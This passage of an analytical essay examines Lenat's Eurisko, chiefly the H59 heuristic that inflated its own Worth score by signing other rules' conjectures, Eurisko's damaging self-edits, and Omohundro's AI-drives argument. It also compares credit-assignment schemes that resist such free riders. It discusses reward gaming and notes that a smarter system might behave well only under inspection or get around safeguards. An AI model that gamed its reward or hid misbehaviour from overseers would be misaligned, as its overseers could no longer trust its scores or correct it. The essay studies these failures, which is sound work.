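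Lenat had not told Eurisko how `EQ` and `EQUAL` were related. It collected examples of each and correctly conjectured that `EQ` was a more specialised version of `EQUAL`. One heuristic then suggested trying the faster test before the slower one, as in `(OR (EQ x y) (EQUAL x y))`. This edit is safe because anything that passes `EQ` also passes `EQUAL`, so only the speed can change.

To Lenat's surprise, the new version was faster. A good `EQUAL` should recognise two identical arguments almost immediately, but a small bug in Interlisp-D, the Lisp on his Xerox machines, made it much slower than `EQ` in that case. Programmers fixed the bug at once. Eurisko had found a real fault in software that other people used, and anyone could confirm it by timing the function.

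Eurisko then replaced `EQUAL` with `EQ` in its own code, which was unsafe. If a routine used `EQUAL` to check whether a new list was already in a collection, the version with `EQ` would miss any copy built separately, and duplicates would pile up. The routine would raise no error, so the mistake could go unnoticed for some time.

Lenat reported that most of these replacements of `EQUAL` with `EQ` were "downright bugs". He had written the code fairly carefully, so where he had used the slower `EQUAL`, he usually needed it. Most of the reverse changes were useless, although occasionally one was an improvement. The mistake came from a general heuristic for replacing a function with a faster one wherever possible if the faster one could *often* do the same job, which introduced bugs in the places where it couldn't.

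Eurisko made a similar discovery about `NCONC`, a fast alternative to `APPEND`. Both join two lists, but `APPEND` copies the first list, while `NCONC` saves time by changing the original. The extra items then also appear in any other part of the program that uses the original list. Eurisko used these two cases to define a class of fast but dangerous functions, a concept Lenat considered useful for Interlisp programmers.

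Eurisko also learned from the errors it caused by removing conditions from tests. For example, `(AND (NUMBERP x) (GREATERP x 10))` checks whether *x* is a number and then whether it is greater than 10. Without the first condition, the second may compare a word with 10 and cause an error. Eurisko found that the conditions in an `AND` sometimes had to run in sequence, and that removing one was likely to work only when they were independent. This was more useful than a ban on editing `AND` because it separated the risky cases from the others.

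The worst damage followed from a sensible analysis in which Eurisko defined the set of structures that could be `EQUAL` without being `EQ`, then took everything outside that set. This gave it the concept of a Lisp atom, a basic object such as a name, as opposed to a list. Lenat wrote that Eurisko could then destroy its environment by overwriting the `CDR` of atoms.

In a list, the `CDR` points to the remaining items. An atom has no remaining items, so writing to its `CDR` can overwrite information that the Lisp system keeps there. All code that uses a particular name normally shares one atom, so a single bad write can affect many parts of the program.

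Lenat wrote that once Eurisko had this ability, "it was hard to prevent it from happening", and he described no remedy. The protected meta-level would not necessarily have helped, because protected code still relies on the atoms of the Lisp system it runs in, and that system itself would have had to block the write.

Eurisko damaged itself in all of these cases except the harmless test that exposed the Interlisp bug. Lenat compared a large program to thousands of pieces in an unstable equilibrium, where almost any random change causes an error. Eurisko's changes weren't entirely random, since it had information that `EQ` was faster than `EQUAL` and usually gave the same answer, but it had no information about why a particular line needed `EQUAL`.

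### Edits to the control loop

Lenat originally represented the control loop as units so that Eurisko could improve it. Its attempts "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed partly to the program's poor mastery of programming and models of learning. He gave no examples or count, so his paper shows only that none succeeded.

A mistake in the control loop is likely to do more harm than a mistake in a heuristic. A faulty heuristic affects only the tasks it applies to, and Eurisko reviewed each heuristic's performance afterwards. The control loop ran every task, including the reviews. If an edit made the loop skip the reviews, Eurisko might keep running and creating heuristics but never lower the score of a bad one.

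The units were still useful for monitoring. Eurisko could detect and correct a rule whose quick relevance test took longer than its careful one. It did this many times with rules that other heuristics had written. It also recorded each function's average running time and how much that time varied, which helped it recognise possible infinite loops. If a function that usually takes two seconds, and rarely more than four, is still running after five minutes, something has probably gone wrong.

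Infinite loops remained a problem. Johnson describes "mutant" heuristics that did little except trigger themselves again. Miller and Drexler write that, by Lenat's account, Eurisko consistently invented ways to enter infinite loops when it ran for long periods.

Miller and Drexler regarded both these loops and H59 as parasites, a word they used for systems that consume resources and return nothing of value. A time limit would stop a loop but not a rule like H59, which could finish promptly and still take credit for other rules' discoveries.

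### Gaming without a plan

Johnson wrote that H59 had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". The phrase describes the result well but suggests that the rule had tried various methods until one worked. Lenat said only that Eurisko had synthesised H59. The rule could have come from one edit whose effect on its score nobody had predicted, and then survived because the score was high.

H59 gamed its Worth score, and this did not require anything in Eurisko to represent what Worth was for. Miller and Drexler make the same point about selection in general. Genes have no minds or motives, but selection favours the ones that behave as if they wanted to reproduce.

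Eurisko's design probably made H59 easier to find, because its short slots let small edits produce bad heuristics as well as good ones. Lenat did not print the rule, but the behavior he described needs only a test for high Worth and an instruction to add a name to a slot. No program under test in Friedberg's machine could have done this, because the programs could not reach the teacher's records.

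Miller and Drexler thought H59 was typical of what such a system would produce. In biology, an evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no other strategy can displace once it dominates, and they named self-reward as the stable strategy in Eurisko. A rule that signs only its own discoveries cannot easily displace rules that sign everything, because those rules also take credit for its discoveries. Miller and Drexler called many of the points in their paper initial hypotheses, and they could test this one only against Lenat's reports.

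Lenat's group could catch H59 by watching it, because it had no plan and put its name on conjectures whether or not anyone was monitoring it. A program that could model its evaluator might behave well during an inspection, or look for another way to earn credit after its designers had blocked this one. Eurisko could get around a new safeguard only if another edit happened to produce a rule that did so.

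### Omohundro's chess robot

Twenty years after Miller and Drexler's paper, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made a much broader argument about programs that change themselves in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves.

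He explained the reasoning in a ten-minute talk, published with a transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). When a system changes its own software, the change affects everything it does afterwards. A better algorithm helps it for the rest of its existence, but a small mistake that changes its goals could make it work against its present goals for just as long. A system that can foresee this will therefore study itself carefully before making changes, state its goals clearly, and protect them.

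Omohundro then considered a chess-playing robot that counts its wins in a register, a small piece of memory. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, a sub-program could stop playing chess and just increase the number. He compared this to rats with wires in their brains' pleasure centres, which pressed a lever for stimulation and refused food. His solution was to define the goal as what the designer wants to happen in the world, in this case winning chess games.

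H59 closely resembles the chess robot's sub-program, because it was a part of Eurisko that raised its own Worth without being useful. The case supports Omohundro's claim that a system which rewards an internal record is vulnerable to its own parts. It is especially good evidence because it happened during ordinary research, when the researchers were pleased with the score and had no reason to look for cheating.

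Eurisko gives much less support to Omohundro's claim that advanced systems will protect their goals. It promoted the rule H59 almost to the top of the scale instead of defending its scoring system against it, and people had to intervene. It also edited its own code without the careful study that Omohundro predicted, and repeatedly broke it. These failures don't refute him, because his argument applies to systems that can foresee the effects of their changes, which Eurisko could barely do.

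His solution would also have been difficult to apply to Eurisko. Lenat wanted heuristics that led to real discoveries, so in a sense the goal already concerned something beyond the number, but Eurisko could evaluate a heuristic only from its records of what the heuristic had done. A system that simply keeps whatever scores well cannot reject a false record, as a system could if it understood the difference between winning a game and increasing a counter.

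In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call arguments like Omohundro's "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical". H59 is a real example of one part of the argument, but one example cannot support a claim about AI systems of every design. Lenat did not report how many heuristics Eurisko had produced by then, or how many of the others took false credit, so we cannot calculate a rate. The case does support the narrower conclusion that a program is at risk if its parts can write to the records that determine their credit, that credit gives them more influence, and the program keeps producing new variants.

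Omohundro also argued that an intelligent system would treat any restriction on changing its code as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another program to do what it could not do itself. Lenat's protected meta-level was such a restriction, and he reported no case of Eurisko getting past it. That is weak evidence against Omohundro, because Eurisko could not have recognised the restriction as an obstacle or planned a way around it.

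## How far the Eurisko record can be checked

Nearly everything people know about H59, the broken control loop and the heuristic that deleted itself comes from Lenat, who wrote the 1983 report and was the source for later writers such as Johnson. Outsiders first checked his reporting on AM, because he had published far more of that program's contents than of Eurisko's.

### The dispute over AM

An appendix to Lenat's thesis set out AM's heuristics one by one, so readers could compare them with his account of how the program ran. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) thought AI researchers built large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left nobody a stable base for further work. Their example was AM, which performed impressively but used obscure techniques.

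Lenat answered an early version of the critique in October 1982. He agreed with its moral and wished the two critics had dissected someone else's program. He also conceded many of their detailed points about basic matters, such as where AM kept a rule and when that rule ran. For example, Lenat explained that AM's rules for suggesting new tasks sat in one long list, and that AM ran the whole list whenever the priority of its top task fell below a threshold. He had moved these rules around from month to month. He had also never filed the rules for judging interest where his own scheme implied they belonged.

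The biggest mismatch between Lenat's thesis and AM was in the number of rules. The thesis listed 243, but Lenat had often coded three of them as one block of Lisp, so the program had about 150, some of them very big. The thesis's appendix showed short, separate rules instead of these large blocks. Lenat later blamed blocks like these for the failure of his first attempts to make heuristics edit one another.

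In his defence, Lenat said the thesis had described the control structure accurately and had only left out detail about the rules. He also said it could not have been too sloppy, because the critics had guessed the right answer to each of their early questions. But they needed him to confirm the guesses. He said the passages they found obscure, about writing and testing tiny Lisp programs, were central to why AM worked. This weakens his defence, because it means the thesis was least clear about the part that mattered most.

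Lenat and Brown published their account of how AM worked as a five-page conference paper in 1983 and in a longer version in 1984. Their explanation centred on the close fit between Lisp and mathematics. It was a serious account, but it did little to meet the critics' wider demand for better standards of reporting.

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM "a methodological failure of AI" in an online posting, because nobody had done follow-up studies to find the causes of its successes and failures. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, was more favorable, noting that most AI projects were dropped after a handful of examples and that Lenat's attempts to explain AM's problems were somewhat unusual. Lenat did follow up his own work, but mostly by building a new program and explaining past results in hindsight. Dietterich wanted analysis and experiments that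 could separate one cause from another.

### Haase's reconstruction

Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, partly reimplemented AM and Eurisko, and the first version of his own discovery program, Cyrano, followed Lenat's descriptions almost directly. The work led him to a more specific criticism than Ritchie and Hanna's, about the step by which AM had reached numbers.

That step depended on a heuristic called CANONIZE. Lenat had given AM a test for whether two lists were equal, and AM had generalised it into a test for whether they were the same size. CANONIZE then searched for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size would become equal. It replaced every item with the symbol T, so `(A B C)` and `(X Y Z)` both became `(T T T)`. Lenat named the resulting lists "Numbers", and AM went on to define addition and multiplication on them.

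Haase objected that AM had produced a token that a person could read as the number three, rather than the concept of all lists with three members. Lenat supplied the connection when he chose the name. CANONIZE also recognised only a few relations between lists, those produced by simple changes such as reordering or deleting items. A list of identical Ts left it no structure to work on, so AM used CANONIZE exactly once. Haase thought that heuristics that could not process their own results further contributed significantly to AM's eventual failure.

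Lenat attributed the decline to AM's definitions growing too long for small edits to make sense. Haase's account is compatible with this and easier to check, because Haase makes a definite claim about the code of one heuristic.

Haase's work gives Eurisko's record only modest support. Lenat's descriptions were good enough for an outsider to build a program of the same general design. But by 1987 Haase had replaced the system of units and slots with a different representation, and Cyrano had not yet progressed far enough to show what its version of CANONIZE could do. No rebuilt program could confirm that a particular rule had once scored 999.

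### How much of the judging Lenat did

Schmidhuber complained that Eurisko relied on its user and, as Ren and colleagues restate it, that the program had no truly autonomous loop that assigned credit and acted on it. He was not a neutral observer, since he was proposing his own self-improving method in the same work, but Lenat's report supports much of what he said.

Lenat described several smaller interventions besides his daily review of the heuristics. Someone started the Traveller work by pointing to the Games topic with a cursor. After Eurisko had discovered most of its concepts in number theory, Lenat "hand-smoothed" them, for example by replacing a valid but slow factoring method with a fast one.

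The criticism applies less to the fleets. Eurisko could improve its ships without Lenat because a simulated battle had a winner regardless of his opinion of the design. Heuristics were harder to judge because the value of each depended on everything it might later help to find, and Lenat intervened most often in judging them.

Lenat's interventions are unlikely to explain H59's score. During the Traveller runs he rewarded heuristics that he understood and liked, and at first nobody in his group understood H59. If he applied the same standard to H59, Eurisko must have raised its Worth almost to the maximum without his help. His reviews may have hidden other failures, though. A faulty rule that he deleted after one night had little time to do damage, and he published no tally of such rules.

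Other people at Stanford also assessed the project. The university's archives hold *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* (the catalogue's spelling), a three-page report that Barbara Hayes-Roth wrote in May 1983 with contributions from Michael Genesereth and Edward Feigenbaum. The catalogue entry does not give their verdict, but the report is open to researchers. The same collection includes Lenat's draft proposal for Eurisko from March 1982. Both documents date from when the program was running.

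### The files in the Stanford archive

For about forty years, nobody outside Lenat's circle could check his account of Eurisko against the code. He had let other people at Stanford use AM, but he guarded Eurisko closely. When asked in later decades, he said he had kept no copy of either program.

The programmer White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes how the files were found. On 24 November 2023, he was discussing Lenat's thesis in an online chat and remembered a passage that gave the names and location of AM's files on the Stanford system. The file names were distinctive enough to search for, unlike "AM", and a search led to SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's online archive of files from the Stanford AI Laboratory. Lenat's old user area was there, with AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller.

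Earlier searches had failed because a password protected these files until Lenat's death in August 2023. The code was dense and often uncommented, and the Eurisko and Traveller files were less clearly separated than those for AM. White_Flame thought the program might be complete. Another programmer, seveno4, then ran Eurisko "with almost no changes" in Medley, a restored version of Xerox's Interlisp system.

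The recovered files may not be the versions Lenat wrote about. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame notes that one of the main AM files is much newer than the rest, and that Lenat had split another in two since he wrote the thesis. Older versions of the newer file survive in the archive, and AM may need one of them to run properly. Anyone who wants to test Ritchie and Hanna's points against the code will first have to work out which files belong together.

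### Experiments with the recovered program

Anyone can now run Lenat's Eurisko by following the few lines of instructions that seveno4 published. The user can set how much the program prints while it works, on a scale from 0 to 100.

A reader can confirm the program's structure from the code of a running copy, including which slots a heuristic had, which heuristics Eurisko started with, and which functions raised or lowered a Worth score. The most useful check is whether any of those functions read the names of a unit's discoverers. If they do, a rule could have raised its own score by adding its name to a unit's discoverers, as Lenat said.

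An experimenter could also test this directly by writing a rule by hand that adds its own name to every highly rated conjecture, adding it to Eurisko, and watching the rule's Worth. If the score climbed towards 1000, that would show that this version of the program had the weakness, but not that Eurisko had found the rule by itself.

Getting Eurisko to find H59 again on its own would be much harder. Eurisko did its Traveller work on Xerox machines, and any rules it created there are lost unless Lenat copied them to the laboratory's computer. A new run would make different choices, without Lenat's reviews to steer it. Failure to produce such a rule would show little. If a rule like H59 appeared in one long run out of twenty, ten such runs would have about a 60% chance of missing it.

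A few of Eurisko's results should not reappear. For instance, testing `EQ` before `EQUAL` helped because of the bug in Interlisp-D. If Medley still has the fix, the trick should no longer help.

Nobody appears to have published a search of the recovered code or logs for H59, the credit records or the protected meta-level. White_Flame does not mention H59 in his account of the find. This gap in the research doesn't count against Lenat, since the files may well contain evidence that nobody has looked for.

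The numbering of the heuristics gives some reason to look for H59 in the surviving files. Lenat added H61, H62 and H63 by hand for the Traveller work, and he created the unit for the energy gun on 4 June 1981. If he and Eurisko numbered heuristics in order, H59 already existed when that work began, so it may date from before the runs on the Xerox machines. The protected meta-level is harder to date. The surviving files may come from before Lenat added it, so its absence from them would not show that it never existed.

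### How the story changed

*Note to Self* (Hobby Pages, 2025) tried to check the basic facts about the 1981 tournament and found them "drifting into the legend and folklore territory". The fleet itself is fairly well documented. Lenat cites a 1981 article in a Traveller magazine, the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, which reported the results and printed the complete design.

The transcript posted by collins355 matches Lenat's figures for the number of ships and their agility. At the listed price, the 75 main ships cost about 977 billion credits, just inside the budget. Each had a crew of 131. Lenat's example of the crew loophole used 101, but a first hit would have cut either number to 100. Some later writers describe the fleet as a swarm of small, agile ships, but most of the ships don't fit that description.

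K. Eric Drexler's early retelling in *Engines of Creation* is close to the original account. Traveller players quote it in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*. Drexler wrote that the other contestants laughed at the fleet and then lost to it, which agrees with Lenat's remark that experienced players jeered. Drexler also credited the win to Lenat and Eurisko together, a detail that shorter versions often omit.

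Johnson put the number of simulated battles before the 1981 tournament at about 10,000, a figure that Lenat's report does not include. That number is possible, but the schedule would have been tight. At two minutes each, the shortest time Lenat gave, the battles would have taken 333 hours, or 28 twelve-hour nights on one machine. Lenat had about a month if he began when he created the energy gun. He sometimes used more than one machine, which could have shortened the time needed.

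Accounts differ on what H59 did. Lenat wrote that the rule put itself down as "one of the discoverers" of a conjecture, which suggests that the rule actually responsible was still listed too. According to the Eurisko entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, H59 inserted its name as "the creator" of other useful heuristics. This wording may come from Johnson's version, which mentions MyCreator slots.

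H59 would have taken only a share of the credit if it added its name to a list, but all of it if it replaced the only name in a slot. The rule that earned the credit would then have had none, and Eurisko would have been more likely to neglect good rules. MyCreator sounds like a slot with a single entry, but Lenat never said that H59 used it. Johnson may have got that detail from interviewing Lenat. The recovered code should at least show whether MyCreator could hold several names.

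In a popular account of the 1982 tournament, Eurisko won by destroying its own damaged ships to keep them from slowing the fleet. This may come from something Lenat said later, but his 1983 report doesn't mention it. He wrote that his opponent in the final resigned without firing a shot, so sinking damaged ships cannot have decided that match. The story may have grown out of the regional tournament that February, where Eurisko designed ships to send out and lose one at a time, although the enemy sank them.

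The threat to end the tournaments has a better source, because Johnson quotes Lenat himself saying the organisers "basically asked us not to compete again". Yet in the report, which Lenat revised in October 1982, he listed a rule change planned for July 1983 and wrote, "We look forward to the new challenge."

Both statements can be true if the organisers spoke to him after that October. Lenat may also have remembered a complaint as an ultimatum two years later. No organiser's account is available to settle which happened. The condition has become stricter in the retelling. In the Alignment Forum's entry, the organisers would cancel the competition if Lenat entered again, whether or not he won.

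### The main claims, graded

| Grade | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Eurisko was a working program | The source survives and runs in Medley |
| Documented | Its fleet won in 1981 | A magazine article from that year, cited by Lenat |
| Documented | AM's printed rules differed from its code | Lenat conceded this himself |
| Reported by Lenat alone | Eurisko won again in 1982 | His report and his interview with Johnson; tournament records could confirm it |
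| Reported by Lenat alone | H59 signed other rules' conjectures and reached 999 | One paragraph in 1983, with no printed code or log |
| Reported by Lenat alone | Lenat protected part of the code, and a heuristic deleted itself | The same report |
| Reported by Lenat alone | The organisers threatened to end the tournaments if he won in 1983 | His interview with Johnson |
| Later embellishment | H59 became "the creator" of other heuristics | Lenat wrote "one of the discoverers" |
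| Later embellishment | The 1982 fleet won by destroying its own ships | Absent from the 1983 report, in which the last opponent resigned before any shots |
| Later embellishment | The organisers would cancel if Lenat merely entered | Lenat's version required him to enter and win |

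## Theories of paying the parts of a program for results

Lenat's report doesn't give the formula that turned a rule's record into its Worth, so nobody can recalculate H59's score from the report. A made-up example shows how much the choice of formula can matter, though Eurisko may have calculated Worth quite differently.

### A rule that signs only the best work

Suppose each rule's score is its average credit over the conjectures that carry its name. An honest rule makes ten conjectures, one worth 900 and nine worth 300 each, for an average of 360. Another rule, the signer, makes no conjectures and adds its name only to the one worth 900.

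| Credit scheme | Honest rule | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| Copied: every name gets the full value | 360 | 900 |
| Split: the names share the value equally | 315 | 450 |
| Removal: each rule gets the value that disappears without it | 360 | 0 |

When the program copies credit, it awards 4,500 points for 3,600 points of work. Splitting the credit brings the total back to 3,600, but the signer still has a higher average per conjecture. It gets 450 points for its only conjecture, while the honest rule gets 450 for one conjecture and 300 for each of nine others, an average of 315.

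The signer does well because it is selective. If it signed all ten conjectures and split the credit, both rules would average 180. Splitting does not stop the first signer from profiting, but it does limit how many can, since a second signer on the same conjecture would bring all three rules to an average of 300.

Controlling the record does stop this. If fixed code fills in the names and no rule can change them, the signer never appears on the list, and the honest rule averages 360 whether the program copies credit or splits it. Lenat's protected meta-level may have worked this way. A removal test gets the same result without using names.

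### What a removal test costs

Let V be the value of everything the program produces. The removal credit for rule *i* is

V(all rules) − V(all rules except *i*).

Without the signer, the program still makes conjectures worth 3,600 points, so the signer gets 0. Without the honest rule, the program makes no conjectures, so the honest rule gets all 3,600 points, or 360 per conjecture.

Testing a hundred of Eurisko's heuristics with one extra 12-hour run each would have taken 1,200 hours, nearly as long as all its work on fleets. One run each would still have been too few if the results depended partly on luck. Suppose a program's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 100, and a rule adds 20 points on average. About 200 runs with the rule and 200 without it are needed for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

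Removal credits also don't add up to the result's value when rules depend on one another. If two rules are both needed for a result worth 900, removing either one loses everything, so each gets 900 and the credits total 1,800. Two interchangeable rules each get nothing, as the first section noted. The Shapley value, a fairer measure from game theory, averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could join. It gives each rule half the value in both cases and still gives the signer 0, but calculating it requires knowing the value of every combination of rules.

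The test can also fail in a self-modifying program because one rule can make others depend on it. Suppose the signer edits the honest rule so that it runs only while the signer is present. Removing the signer now stops all ten conjectures, so the test gives the signer the full 3,600 points. To avoid this, the experimenter would have to restore the other rules to their versions from before the signer edited them, which again requires a record that the signer can't change.

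### Holland's bucket brigade

John Holland of the University of Michigan designed a scheme that needs much less computation and rewards rules while the program runs. He used it in classifier systems, programs whose rules communicate by posting messages. Each rule, or classifier, posts a new message when existing messages satisfy its condition.

As Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, explains, every rule has a number called its strength. Rules whose conditions hold compete to run, and rule C makes the bid

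b = c × r × s,

where *s* is its strength, *r* measures how specific its condition is, and *c* is a constant such as 1/8. The highest bidders run. Each winner subtracts its bid from its strength and pays it to the rules whose messages satisfied its condition. If several rules sent such messages, they share the bid equally. When the environment pays a reward, all the rules active at that moment share it equally.

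Holland compared each rule to a middleman, who stays in business by selling for at least as much as he paid. Suppose rule A triggers B, B triggers C, and C earns a reward of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its current strength. A's bid leaves the system because A responds to a message from the environment.

| Completed runs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
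| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| Very many | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The reward reaches C in the first run, B in the second and A in the third. Each rule's strength stops growing when its bid equals its income, which happens here at a strength of 500. Holland emphasised that the scheme needs no complicated bookkeeping. The program never has to work out which rules contributed to the reward, so there is no list of contributors to which a rule like H59 could add its name.

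Specific rules bid more because Holland assumed that a rule requiring more information was more likely to be relevant. This also lets a general rule survive alongside its exceptions, because it loses nothing when a specific rule outbids it in a case where it would be wrong.

The method is slow because a rule that acts *n* steps before the reward has to wait about *n* repetitions for its share. Holland proposed a rule that stays active throughout a plan, such as one for going home. This rule collects part of the reward on arrival. The next time the plan starts, it passes a larger bid directly to the rule that triggered it, so the opening move of a long plan can gain strength on its second use.

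### Free riders in the bucket brigade

Holland considered how one rule might "parasitize" another, C. The parasite sends C the right message but doesn't prepare the environment for C's action, so C often fails to run. When that happens, the parasite loses the bid it has already paid. If C runs after one in ten of the parasite's messages and pays it 50 each time, the parasite earns an average of 5 per message. If each rule bids a tenth of its strength, the parasite's strength settles at 50, too low to compete with rules at 500.

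He set aside the case where the parasite and the useful rule are active together. Under his formula, if B does the work and the parasite posts the same message at the same time, C splits its bid of 50 between them. B's strength then falls towards 250, and the parasite's rises towards the same value. The parasite gains as the signer did under split credit, except that it only has to act at the right moment.

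The reward is even easier to exploit. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that many of Holland's rules are active at once and no rule clearly owns the reward. A rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action makes the whole system do worse. Suppose three rules split a reward of 60 equally. If a fourth joins them and its action cuts the reward to 40, each rule gets 10. The newcomer gains 10 while the system loses 20.

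Holland's going-home rule and this free rider both receive a share of the reward because they are active at the end. The formula gives them equal shares, although only the going-home rule helps connect the reward to the start of the plan.

Baum and Durdanovic, citing a 1989 critical review by Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg, wrote that classifier systems had never managed to chain rules together dynamically to solve interesting problems. Long chains are vulnerable to both of the scheme's weaknesses, because the reward takes many runs to reach the early rules and free riders can take part of it along the way.

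Wilson's later system, XCS, scored rules by how accurately they predicted their payoff, even if the payoff was small. According to *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014), its legacy is that modern classifier systems search for rules using accuracy as the measure of usefulness. Scoring rules this way removes the advantage of a rule that sometimes collects a large reward by luck. However, a free rider that reliably collects the same share could still predict it accurately, so accuracy does not replace a test of whether the rule helped.

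### Baum's Hayek economy

Eric Baum tried to remove the free riders by giving the reward an owner. He named his program Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* describes the first version, in which market prices came to approximate the future reward from using each part of the program.

Baum and Igor Durdanovic later built a version called Hayek3. Its parts, which they called agents, were small programs, each with a sum of money. At every step, each agent simulated its actions and put a value on the result. It then bid that value or all its money, whichever was less. The highest bidder bought control of the world from the previous winner, carried out its actions, and collected any reward that followed. It then received the next winner's bid. Its profit at step *t* was therefore

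reward(*t*) + bid(*t* + 1) − bid(*t*).

Suppose three agents bid 10, 40 and 80 in turn, and the last earns a reward of 100. Their profits are 30, 40 and 20, which add up to 90, the reward minus the first bid. The second and third agents each pay their bid to the agent before them, so these payments don't change the group's total profit.

An agent that did nothing could not simply share the reward of 100. It would have to outbid the agent offering 80, and if it paid 85 for a situation that then sold for 80, it would lose 5. It could profit from buying an underpriced situation, but its higher bid would go to the previous owner, who had brought that situation about. Even this speculation would push prices towards what situations are worth.

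Baum and Durdanovic based the design on a few principles, citing Miller and Drexler for some of them: everything has an owner, agents trade voluntarily, and no money is created or lost when it changes hands. If the agents also accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the total reward from the world. The agents did not need to understand this, because those that traded badly went broke.

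Rich agents created mutated copies of themselves, gave them starting money, and took a share of their profits. When an agent's money fell below its starting sum, Hayek deleted the agent and returned the remaining money to its creator. Agents also paid a small tax on the computing they used.

An auction can still bankrupt a useful rule. Suppose a rule for braking in an emergency bids 90 so that it always wins, and the rule that drives on afterwards bids 40. The braking rule loses 50 each time it runs and eventually goes broke. Baum and Durdanovic noted that people naturally use high bids to set priorities, but in Hayek and in classifier systems, a rule survives only if the bids that follow it are higher on average. Some sensible programs are therefore unstable in these economies.

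### What Hayek learned to stack

The main test was a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack was a fixed model, and the program had to rearrange the other blocks until a particular stack matched the model. The program could pick up only the top block of a stack. It earned a reward only if the copy was correct when it declared that it had finished, so hundreds of actions might pass without any feedback.

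Hayek3 started with random programs and small puzzles, then got larger ones as it improved. Within a few hundred thousand puzzles, it could copy a stack of 100 blocks almost every time. In the best run, it solved almost 90% of puzzles with stacks of 200 blocks in three colours. Training took about a week on a computer of the time, but the finished program solved a new puzzle in seconds.

Some agents removed wrong blocks from the copy, about a thousand others each tried a different way of adding blocks, and another kind declared the puzzle finished. Most bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the agent that made the most progress usually won the next auction.

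These results depended on a function called NumCorrect, which the researchers had written to count the correct blocks from the bottom up. Without it, Hayek3 evolved an approximate version and solved stacks of about 50. Reaching the exact version required a large jump in the code, much like the cliffs in Minsky's mesa phenomenon. To make the exact version easier to find, the researchers added an instruction that chose randomly between two pieces of code. An agent could then try a new piece half the time before a mutation made it permanent. With this instruction, Hayek3 consistently found the exact function, but ran so slowly that it had reached only 20 blocks after a week.

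Baum and Durdanovic compared their program's 200 blocks with at most 8 for competing methods. A neural network reached 8 with NumCorrect and 4 without it, on an easier puzzle that did not require it to declare when it had finished. The fairest comparison without NumCorrect is therefore about 50 blocks for their program against 4 for the neural network.

The control runs provide better evidence for the payment scheme itself. In one set, the researchers picked each auction's winner at random, with higher bids giving better odds, instead of always picking the highest bidder. Those runs never got past six blocks, even with NumCorrect. The change violated the owner's property rights, because an owner could no longer be sure of keeping the world by outbidding everyone else. It also let worse actions win more often, which may account for some of the decline.

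In other runs, Baum and Durdanovic let agents create money. The agents learned to exploit every method of doing so and did not solve the hard puzzles. When too much money leaked out, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. The signer also profits from newly created credit when a program copies credit, since it receives 900 points that nobody else gives up.

Hayek also rewarded agents for creating or editing other agents, much as Eurisko credited a rule for the units it made. In one version, special agents did this work and received a tenth of the resulting agents' profits, plus a small constant sum. They did 30% to 50% better than a control in which the program replaced their creations with random mutants, so they had learned something useful. But matching patterns in code took so much time that this version did no better overall than the simpler one.

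None of these agents could claim credit for another's work. Ordinary agents had instructions for inspecting blocks, moving them and declaring the puzzle finished. The special agents could also write new agents, from scratch or by editing a copy of an existing one. But no instruction let an agent take another's money or change the record of who had created an agent. Hayek's auctioneer was itself a protected meta-level. Miller and Drexler had proposed enforcing ownership so strictly that stealing would be as impossible for a program as travelling faster than light is for a person. They also wanted identities that nobody could forge, but this would not have stopped H59, because H59 used its own name. Eurisko would also have needed a rule that only the owner of a conjecture could change its list of discoverers.

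A more recent project, *Economy of Minds*, uses the same basic design. Its AI agents compete in auctions for the right to act, pay one another, and produce mutated copies when they get rich.

### Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm

Hayek paid separate agents. A program that keeps changing a single set of rules has a different problem, because the value of an early change may depend on later changes it made possible. Schmidhuber, who had criticised Eurisko for relying on its user, helped develop an automatic test for such changes. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes the test in detail.

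Before each change, the program saves the old version of whatever it is about to alter. From time to time it runs the test, which looks at its total reward so far, R(*t*). The average reward per step since an earlier time *u* is

(R(*t*) − R(*u*)) / (*t* − *u*).

The test starts with the latest surviving change. It keeps that change if the average since it was made is higher than the average since the previous surviving change, or since the start if there is none. Otherwise it undoes the change and repeats the comparison for the previous one.

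Suppose a program's total reward is 8 at step 60, 15 at step 80 and 20 at step 100. It changed itself at steps 60 and 80. At step 100 the averages are:

| Since step | Reward gained | Steps | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 − 15 = 5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 40 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |

The program undoes the change at step 80, because its average reward since then, 0.25 per step, is below its average since step 60, 0.30. It keeps the change at step 60, because 0.30 is above its lifetime average of 0.20. The average since step 80 is also above the lifetime average, but the program had been earning 0.35 per step just before that change. After every test, the average since each surviving change is higher than the average since the surviving change before it.

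This method gives an early change credit for everything that follows, including later improvements it may have made possible. Each change also gets only one trial. If the tasks had become harder at step 80, the test would have undone a harmless change. If they had become easier, a useless change could have survived, at least until the next test. Changes made between two tests are kept or undone together, so a useless change can also survive because of a good one.

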